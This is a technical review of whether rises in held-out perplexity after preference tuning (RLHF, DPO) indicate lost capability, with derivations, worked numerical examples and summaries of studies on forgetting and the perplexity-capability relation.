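# Whether held-out perplexity measures the capability a language model loses in preference tuning

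## Perplexity, preference tuning and what counts as damage

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and on human judgements about which answers are better. Training on those judgements is called preference tuning. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better prediction. Researchers compute it on held-out documents, which the model did not see in training.

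Preference tuning usually raises a model's perplexity on held-out text. An assistant can follow instructions far better than the base model it came from and still predict an encyclopaedia article or a novel less well. Some researchers interpret the rise as lost knowledge or reasoning. Others regard it as a side effect of training a model to answer people rather than to continue documents. The disagreement matters in practice because perplexity would be a convenient check for damage if it measured lost capability. It takes little compute and needs no test questions.

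### Log loss and perplexity

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The program that cuts the text into tokens is the tokenizer. For a text of $N$ tokens, log loss (or cross-entropy) is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

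With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, $e^{L}$. A model that split its probability evenly among $k$ tokens at every step would have a perplexity of $k$.

Take the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees", with the first word as given, and invented probabilities for a base model and its tuned version:

| Next token | Base model: probability | Base model: loss | Tuned model: probability | Tuned model: loss |
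|---|---|---|---|---|
| boils | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| at | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| degrees | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| **Average loss** | | **1.21** | | **1.78** |
| **Perplexity** | | **3.3** | | **5.9** |

Tuning has changed only how the model continues a text that opens with "Water". The model predicts the boiling point as well as before, yet perplexity has risen by almost 80%. Perplexity would have risen to the same 5.9 if the probability of "100" had fallen tenfold instead, from 0.4 to 0.04. The average doesn't show which token caused the rise.

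Two perplexities are comparable only if they come from the same text and the same tokenizer. Some texts are harder to predict than others, and the tokenizer determines how many tokens the loss is averaged over. Suppose another tokenizer splits "boils" and "degrees" into two tokens each, so that the phrase has six tokens instead of four. If the base model gives the whole phrase the same probability, the total loss stays at 4.83 nats, but the average per token drops and perplexity falls from 3.3 to 2.2, even though the model predicts the phrase no better. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizer design, describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

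The common remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the raw text. With $B$ for the number of bytes, *Byte Language Models* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

The scored part of the example is 21 bytes long, so the base model gets 0.33 bits per byte under either tokenizer. But bits per byte can still favor some tokenizers over others. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, these models did best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size differed by 0.88 bits per byte. This matters when comparing model families, but tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so plain perplexity is good enough for comparing one model before and after tuning.

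No model can bring log loss on real text down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If the data follow a distribution $p$ and the model predicts with $q$, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\ln q] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the average loss of a perfect predictor on data that follow $p$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from predicting with $q$ instead of $p$. If a sentence continues with "he" half the time and "she" half the time, a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20 nats, and the difference of 0.51 is the KL divergence.

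### What each kind of tuning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Its data are prompts with example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models, and paid contractors to write the answers. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, training minimises

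$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum appears because the probability of an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining, but on different text, so the model is still learning to predict what a person wrote.

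Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) drops that aim. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the team trained a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network that outputs a single score for an answer. Its training loss is $-\mathbb{E}\,[\ln\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))]$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer of a pair, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The language model then writes its own answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to maximise

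$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the tuned model is penalized for moving away from it. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this KL penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. The objective includes no human text to predict, so no part of it refers to a token that "actually came next". The KL penalty applies only to answers that the tuned model itself produces, so it does not directly limit how badly the model may come to predict human text such as a newspaper.

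One variant of preference tuning is an exception in that part of its objective is a next-token loss. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores on several public benchmarks fall during RLHF, which they called an alignment tax, and they countered it by adding a term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining documents.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to the RLHF objective fixes a relation between rewards and model probabilities, so that one can write the reward in terms of the model and train on the pairs directly. Let $d(y)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of an answer. The loss is then

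$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w)-d(y_l)\,]\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss is closer to SFT than RLHF is, since it contains log-probabilities of written answers, but it depends only on how much training widens the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 nats and that of the rejected answer by 18. The loss improves from 0.69 to 0.24, although the chosen answer becomes about 150 times less likely, which would count as a failure under SFT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that such joint falls are common in practice.

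### What counts as damage

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". To apply this, an evaluator has to state the task, what counts as success, and the background conditions, which for a language model include the prompt and the way of sampling answers. Capability damage is then a fall in what a model can do on tasks that matter, under a stated way of prompting and scoring. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a study of forgetting after fine-tuning, supplies a usable formula. With $A$ for accuracy, $\pi_0$ for the model before training, $\pi_T$ for the model after it, and $M$ tasks that the training did not target, the damage is

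$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[A(\pi_0,T_j)-A(\pi_T,T_j)\big]$$

The number depends on the choice of tasks, and gains on some can hide losses on others. It also depends on giving each model a prompt that suits it, which is hard when one continues documents and the other answers questions. Predicting documents can also matter in itself, for instance to someone who wants to simulate how people write. For that user, a rise in perplexity is damage by definition. The dispute is over whether it also indicates a loss of other abilities, such as recalling facts or solving problems.

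Damage in this sense does not show whether the model has lost knowledge or stopped using it. Suppose a base model completes "The chemical symbol for tungsten is" with "W", but after tuning it responds with a friendly paragraph about the metal's uses that omits the symbol. An evaluator then adds two worked examples before the prompt, gold with "Au" and iron with "Fe", and the model answers "W". Neither example contains the answer, and the word "tungsten" does not suggest it, so the fact must still have been in the model. This is unused knowledge, which returns with a better prompt, a few examples or brief training. If the symbol had returned only after the model was trained on it again, it would have been lost knowledge, though the response to the original prompt would have looked the same.

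The pattern that the tungsten case illustrates is well documented. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term spurious forgetting for drops in performance that reflect a disturbed link between task and knowledge rather than missing knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, for example, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about invented people and then trained it only on facts about new people. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and later declined slowly. The model never saw the old facts again, so the recovery had to draw on what it had kept. The slow decline was real loss, so one training run can produce both spurious forgetting and real loss.

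Large commercial models also encode many facts that they don't reliably recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it in its source. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably recall 25–33% of them. The study did not compare these models with their base versions, so it cannot show how much of the gap between encoding and recall was caused by tuning.

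Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did make that comparison, for six openly available base models and their tuned versions. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and on average tuning made the answers worse. On a different task, judging whether negated statements are true, tuning improved answers that several base models had got wrong, although those models all contained the information. Tuning can evidently improve or worsen how a model uses the information it contains.

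### Three perplexities that are easy to confuse

Reports that tuning "raises perplexity" can refer to three measurements, and the dispute over lost capability concerns one of them, the tuned model's perplexity on human documents. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which compares models by the words each predicts better, reports that this perplexity is more than 4 points higher for the chat version of Llama-2-7B and nearly 3 points higher for a DPO-tuned version of OLMo-7B. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) interprets such rises as a partial loss of "world modeling", the ability to simulate documents from across the internet.

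Developers also measure the tuned model's perplexity on good answers that people wrote to held-out prompts. A rise means the model has become less likely to produce those answers, but the ones it produces instead may be no worse. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models, this perplexity began to rise after one pass through the data, but further passes still improved human ratings.

The remaining measurement scores the fluency of text the tuned model writes, using another model's perplexity rather than its own. Higher perplexity means the text was harder for the second model to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-13B as the scoring model. Among a handful of sample texts, the two with the lowest perplexity were one made up of repetitions and one in very simple language. A tuned model can do well on this score while predicting human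 documents badly.

### The inference in four premises

The step from "held-out perplexity rose" to "tuning damaged the model's abilities" needs four premises:

1. Among base models, lower perplexity goes with greater capability.
2. The relation survives tuning.
3. The held-out text exercises the capability in question.
4. A rise means that the model has lost information, and not only that its output distribution has changed.

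If any of them fails, the rise in perplexity is no longer good evidence of damage. The model may still be damaged, but showing that requires other evidence.

There is strong evidence that perplexity tracks capability among base models. Mayilvahanan and co-authors found that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities, across sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "perplexity-capability correspondence". Tuned models do not meet the same-data condition, because they have also trained on prompts, answers and preferences that the base model never saw. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that the relation holds after tuning, and some of that evidence is unfavourable. In *EvoLM* (2025), a study of training dynamics, the correlation between validation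 perplexity and accuracy on reasoning tasks was close to zero across the tuned models.

Whether the text exercises the capability depends on which tokens contribute most to the average. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, points out that frequent strings can dominate it, and most frequent strings have little to do with chemistry or arithmetic. The average can also hide gains on particular words. The chat version of Llama-2-7B has much higher perplexity than the base model, yet it predicted better on 17 of the 26 groups of words in context where *BehaviorBox* found the two to differ. Even on the text of a test question, perplexity tracks accuracy only loosely. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into the loss from giving one of the listed options at all, from choosing the right one, and from spelling it out. Accuracy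 depends only on the choice, so a tuned model that tends to open with a courteous sentence has a higher loss on the format but may choose just as well.

The last premise is the hardest to test, because a changed distribution and missing information can produce the same perplexity. A model's confidence alone can change perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes conditions under which a confident but less accurate model scores better than a less confident, more accurate one. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial grammar to distinguish suppressed abilities from lost ones. They trained small models on all its rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the rules. Loss on sequences built from the dropped rules rose quickly. But when the dropped rules appeared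 only in the earlier part of a sequence, the models still used them to predict the rest almost perfectly, and that ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. A model that learned two languages and then trained on one showed a similar lag. These experiments show that loss on a kind of text can climb steeply while the model can still interpret that text, but they used next-token fine-tuning, not RLHF or DPO, so they do not settle what preference tuning does.

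## How well perplexity tracks capability before any tuning

The evidence that lower perplexity goes with greater capability among base models comes from experiments that keep the mixture of training text fixed and vary the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. All the models shared one mixture of English and Chinese text, one tokenizer and one architecture. The team tested them on 12 sets of questions by prompting, without fine-tuning. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, at checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts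 of text.

When the team plotted scores against pretraining loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses matched. Across the checkpoints, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and −0.80 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score.

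The weaker figure for MMLU reflects a threshold in loss. On MMLU, GSM8K's school mathematics problems and a Chinese exam benchmark, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. The effect of a given change in loss on capability therefore depends on the starting loss. On this curve, a rise from 2.1 to 2.2 would bring the MMLU score down to chance, while a rise from 2.3 to 2.4 would not lower it.

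Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied the architecture and the training data as well. They analysed over 6,000 checkpoints, some from transformers, the network design behind most language models, and some from Mamba, which works quite differently. For each checkpoint they compared the loss on general text, $L_x$, with the loss on the correct answers to test questions, $L_y$. The two followed a curve of the form

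$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Of everything the team varied, including optimizer settings, only the pretraining data consistently shifted this curve by much. The pairs below, all trained on about 8 billion tokens, show the size of the shift:

| Pretraining data | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
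|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | Mamba, 421M | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 (web pages) | Llama, 417M | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba, 421M | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama, 417M | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba, 421M | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Llama, 417M | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Models trained on the same data have similar losses on general text and similar losses on the answers. Across datasets, similar loss on general text no longer means similar loss on the answers. The Llama models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu predict general text equally well, but their losses on the answers differ by 0.74, mostly because of MMLU. The models trained on the Pile predict general text best but do worse on the answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

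The study measured loss on the answers rather than accuracy, and loss doesn't always predict accuracy. Mamba's loss on a set of hard science questions followed the curve, but its accuracy never beat chance. Two studies from 2026 measured accuracy. Lourie and colleagues, who named the perplexity-capability correspondence, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu and gave them six multiple-choice tests. Models with equal loss had similar scores, even when the team chose their architectures at random. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding the training data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks again followed a single curve against bits per byte, so evidently not every change to the data breaks the relation.

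### Why equal scores at equal loss are not enough

The correspondence concerns models with equal losses. Inferring damage from a rise in perplexity also requires scores to fall reliably as loss rises, and on many tasks they don't. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) were predictable. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss improved.

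The correspondence between loss and task score can still hold when a task's curve is irregular, since all models may follow the same curve. But where the curve is flat, a higher loss doesn't lower the score, and where it slopes the wrong way, a higher loss goes with a better score.

The choice of held-out text matters too. Lourie, Hu and Cho used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on another collection, RedPajama. The RedPajama models scored higher at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher at equal loss on computer code.

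Some of the irregularity may come from the experiments rather than the models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses. The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, and better experiments might raise it.

### Equal loss with unequal ability

Models with almost the same pre-training loss can differ in capability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models to fill in masked words until the loss was close to that limit, then tested them on classification tasks. Larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss, and models kept improving on the tasks after their loss had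 levelled off. The better models were those whose loss changed least when their parameters shifted slightly, a property called flatness.

Du and colleagues object that this result applies only near the minimum loss, which large language models have not reached, and that it concerns models adapted to a task rather than prompted. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on ordinary text with prompted models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. When the researchers added experts but kept the number used per token fixed, loss on general text fell steadily. TriviaQA scores rose as loss fell, but scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose and then declined. At equal training loss, models that used more experts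 per token were better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems raised scores but did not remove the decline.

Mixture-of-experts models sometimes follow the pattern. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that errors on most tasks followed pretraining loss closely, although models that used a smaller share of their experts did worse on some tasks than expected from their loss. Ordinary training choices can also lead a model with lower loss to perform worse. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the models in each group differed only in how strongly pretraining pushed their parameters towards zero. Lower loss usually went with better reasoning after fine-tuning, but three of the five groups contained exceptions. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a very deep network that had slightly lower training loss than a rival but did worse on benchmarks.

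Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, report a more striking mismatch between perplexity and scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, but it is weaker evidence. They fine-tuned 27 small models with perplexities from 89 to 384. All of them scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on GLUE, with almost no relation to perplexity. But models with no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after the same fine-tuning. Because pretraining made no visible difference on GLUE, these scores can't show whether perplexity measures what the models learned in pretraining.

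### A wrong answer with almost no loss

These exceptions are empirical, but Veličković and co-authors at Google DeepMind prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a model can give a wrong answer even when its perplexity is low. In their example, the model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to copy the string.

The proof assumes a decoder-only transformer, which predicts each token from those before it. Its position embeddings, the numbers that encode where each token stands, must be "compact", which roughly means that they stay within fixed bounds however long the input is. Most current models meet this condition. The model always writes the symbol it finds most probable, and no probability can fall all the way to zero. Finally, there must be an endless string $\alpha$ whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, with a probability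 of at least $1-\gamma$ for each correct bit, where $\gamma$ is below one half. The argument then has four steps:

1. By an earlier theorem of Pasten and co-authors, such a transformer makes almost the same predictions for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions.
2. Take the first $N$ bits of $\alpha$ and flip one of them to get a new string, $\beta$. The two strings differ in one position out of $N$, so for large $N$ the share is as small as one likes.
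3. The model's predictions after reading $\beta$ are then so close to its predictions after reading $\alpha$ that it writes $\alpha$ again. Its copy of $\beta$ is wrong at the flipped bit.
4. The log loss on $\beta$ is an average over $N$ bits. Only the flipped bit can have a high loss, and that loss has a ceiling because its probability cannot reach zero. Dividing by $N$ makes it negligible.

For long enough strings, the log loss on $\beta$ therefore gets arbitrarily close to $-\ln(1-\gamma)$ or falls below it, even though the copy is wrong. If the model copies $\alpha$ with complete certainty, the loss on $\beta$ approaches zero. For example, if a string has 1,000 bits and the model gives 999 of them a probability of 0.999 each and the flipped bit 0.001, perplexity is 1.008, compared with 1.001 for a perfect copy.

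The team also tried the task on Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, using a string of 0s and a second string that ended in a 1. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities converged, while the probability that the model would write the final 1 collapsed. The results were noisier than those for a small transformer trained only to copy.

The theorem guarantees that such strings exist but doesn't show how common similar failures are in ordinary text. It also concerns errors that a model can make despite low perplexity, whereas the dispute over tuning is about whether high perplexity is a sign of errors. The second half of the paper is more relevant to that question.

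### Trading accuracy against confidence

Consider a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. It is right in a share $a$ of cases and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$, its confidence. Its log loss is

$$L = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

If its confidence changes to $c'$, the accuracy it needs to keep the same perplexity is

$$a' = \frac{L+\ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c')-\ln c'}$$

Plotting $a'$ against the change in confidence gives an equal-perplexity curve. A model above the curve has lower perplexity than the original, and one below it has higher perplexity, whichever is more accurate. Two invented comparisons show how the ranking can go wrong in both directions:

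| Comparison | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence outruns accuracy | Original | 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| Confidence outruns accuracy | Changed | 84% | 95% | 1.69 |
| Original is too cautious | Original | 90% | 60% | 1.74 |
| Original is too cautious | Changed | 77% | 80% | 1.72 |

In the first comparison, the model becomes more accurate, but its perplexity rises because each remaining error adds more to the loss. Its accuracy would have to reach almost 85% to keep perplexity from rising. As the model's confidence approaches certainty, the accuracy needed approaches 100%. In the second comparison, accuracy drops by 13 points and perplexity improves.

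Veličković and colleagues then checked how often perplexity misranks real models. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings about as long as the training strings, the correlation between log loss and the score for correct answers was −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to answer better. The best checkpoint on these longer strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

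### Why base models line up, and what tuning changes

Base models share an objective, so those trained on the same text all approximate the same distribution $p$. The entropy $H(p)$ is the same for all of them, so any difference in their loss on that text is a difference in KL divergence from $p$. More parameters, text and compute all bring a model closer to $p$, and loss measures how close it is. Answers consist of tokens too, so a model closer to $p$ will usually answer better, provided the training text contains enough material like the question.

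The shared objective also ties confidence to accuracy. For any fixed accuracy $a$ in the formula above, loss is lowest when confidence $c$ equals $a$. The loss is then $-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)$, which falls as accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, so among models that meet this condition in this range, lower perplexity always means higher accuracy. Real base models match confidence to accuracy only approximately, but training on log loss penalizes any mismatch on the training text.

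Preference tuning changes the training data, which matter most to the relation between perplexity and capability. It leaves the tokenizer, the architecture and normally the number of parameters unchanged, but these matter least. RLHF and DPO also replace the objective, so training normally no longer penalizes a mismatch between confidence and accuracy on text such as a newspaper article. The held-out documents resemble the base model's training text but not the conversations on which the tuned model was last trained. Distance from $p$ was a good measure of progress when every model was being trained to approximate $p$, but comparisons among base models cannot show what it measures once training has a different target.

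Perplexity can still track capability after tuning if the models share their data and objective. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that validation loss still ranked models by judged quality within a single fine-tuning recipe, whereas the near-zero correlation in *EvoLM* came from models with different post-training setups.

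## Why preference tuning raises perplexity even when nothing is forgotten

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how ideal tuning would change log loss. If the reference model predicts human answers perfectly, this tuning raises the loss whenever the reward favors some answers over others, even if the model keeps everything it knew.

### The ideal result of RLHF

For a given prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the distribution over answers with the highest average reward, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. Lambert derives the solution as follows:

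1. Write out the KL divergence and divide the whole objective by $-\beta$. The task is now to minimise $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$.
2. Define a new distribution, in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

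3. Substitute it into the first expression, which becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\ln Z(x)$.
4. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best solution is therefore $\pi^*$.

Ideal tuning thus multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the original model while tilting it by the reward. Physicists knew this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution long before language models existed, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

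The effect on log loss follows from taking logarithms. If people's answers to the prompt follow a distribution $p$, tuning changes the expected loss on them by

$$\Delta L=\ln Z(x)-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x,y)]}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model matches human text exactly, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}}=p$. Then $\Delta L$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is positive unless every answer people give gets the same reward. The reference model already predicts human text as well as possible, so any shift toward preferred answers makes prediction worse.

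Because real reference models are imperfect, tuning can lower the loss if human answers receive more reward than the model's own. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the limiting case, where the reward is high for answers the reference model produces too rarely and low for those it produces too often. With the right reward values, RLHF would bring the model exactly to the target distribution. But a reward model trained on human rankings scores answers by how good they are, not by how often people write them.

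### An example with three answers

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, each a single token. People give these answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which the reference model has learned exactly. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Before normalization, tuning multiplies the probability of A by $e^{2}$, or about 7.39, so $Z$ is 4.19. The last two rows of the table add invented models for comparison.

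| Model | A | B | C | Perplexity on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 2.80 |
| Ideally tuned | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 4.32 |
| Tuned, with B and C confused | 0.878 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 4.32 |
| No knowledge of the answers | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.00 |

The added loss is $\ln 4.19-0.5/0.5$, or 0.43 nats, and it raises perplexity by 54%. Yet the ideally tuned model has lost nothing. Dividing the probability of A by 7.39 and rescaling gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 exactly. Even someone who didn't know the reward could see that B is still one and a half times as likely as C. (Temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all the probabilities together, could not restore the original three.)

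The model that has no information about the answers has a lower perplexity than the ideally tuned model, and the confused model has the same perplexity as the ideally tuned one. But the confused model no longer represents that B is more common than C, and dividing out the reward doesn't recover that information.

Perplexity rises more when the KL penalty is weaker. With the same answers and reward, it would be 3.16 for a $\beta$ of 1, 10.5 for 0.25 and about 208 for 0.1. In every case, the same kind of division recovers the reference model.

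### Where real training departs from the ideal

Real training runs do not reach this optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* shows that a model $\pi$ falls short of the best possible value of the objective by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A model that falls short has a different distribution from $\pi^*$, so dividing out the reward would no longer recover the reference model. The remaining difference could be lost information or harmless distortion.

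In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) compared public models with the result of perfect preference training. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers one answer to another, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of the first answer over the second by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With 80% agreement and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million. They used this formula to calculate how often a perfectly trained model would give the preferred answer the higher probability. For four open models, the typical figure was 73–99%, depending on the model and on whether they corrected for answer length. The actual models gave the preferred answer the higher probability only 40–54% of the time. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the test preferences and the developers' training data.

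Chen and colleagues also found that when the reference model ranks two answers in the wrong order, DPO rarely reverses them. Real tuned models therefore keep more of the reference model's ordering than the ideal solution would. This fits the view that tuning leaves much of the original model in place, although the order of two whole answers is weak evidence about particular facts or skills.

Another objection is that undoing the tilt takes a reward score for every possible answer, and someone who has only the tuned model does not have those scores. With both models, one can always construct a reward afterwards, as $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. Undoing the tilt from that reward always restores the reference model, even from the confused model in the table, because the reward already contains the reference probabilities. The existence of a correction therefore does not show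 what a model has kept. The example is informative only because its correction is a single number, which carries no information about how common B and C are, whereas a large reward model could hold a good deal of knowledge of its own.

The derivation also covers only answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't predict how much the loss on a newspaper article will change. That loss changes because the model processes all text with the same parameters. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that the probability of unrelated English sentences rose slightly and then fell during SFT, although the model never trained on them.

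### Trading likelihood for reward

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, prove a related result about the text that a tuned model writes. They score each answer twice, once with the reward model and once by its log-probability under the prior model, which is the model before preference tuning. Let $p$ now stand for the prior model and $q$ for the tuned one. The formula for the optimum gives, for every answer,

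$$\ln p(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}=\ln q(y)+\ln Z$$

Now sample $N$ answers from the tuned model. As $N$ grows, the average of $-\ln q(y)$ settles at the entropy $H(q)$, so that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(y_n)+\frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}r(y_n)\approx \ln Z-H(q)$$

Because the right-hand side is constant, if one large sample has an average reward one unit higher than another, its average log-probability under the prior model must be about $1/\beta$ nats lower. The chance that the left-hand side differs from the constant by more than $\varepsilon$ for a sample of size $N$ is at most $V/(N\varepsilon^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of $\ln q(y)$.

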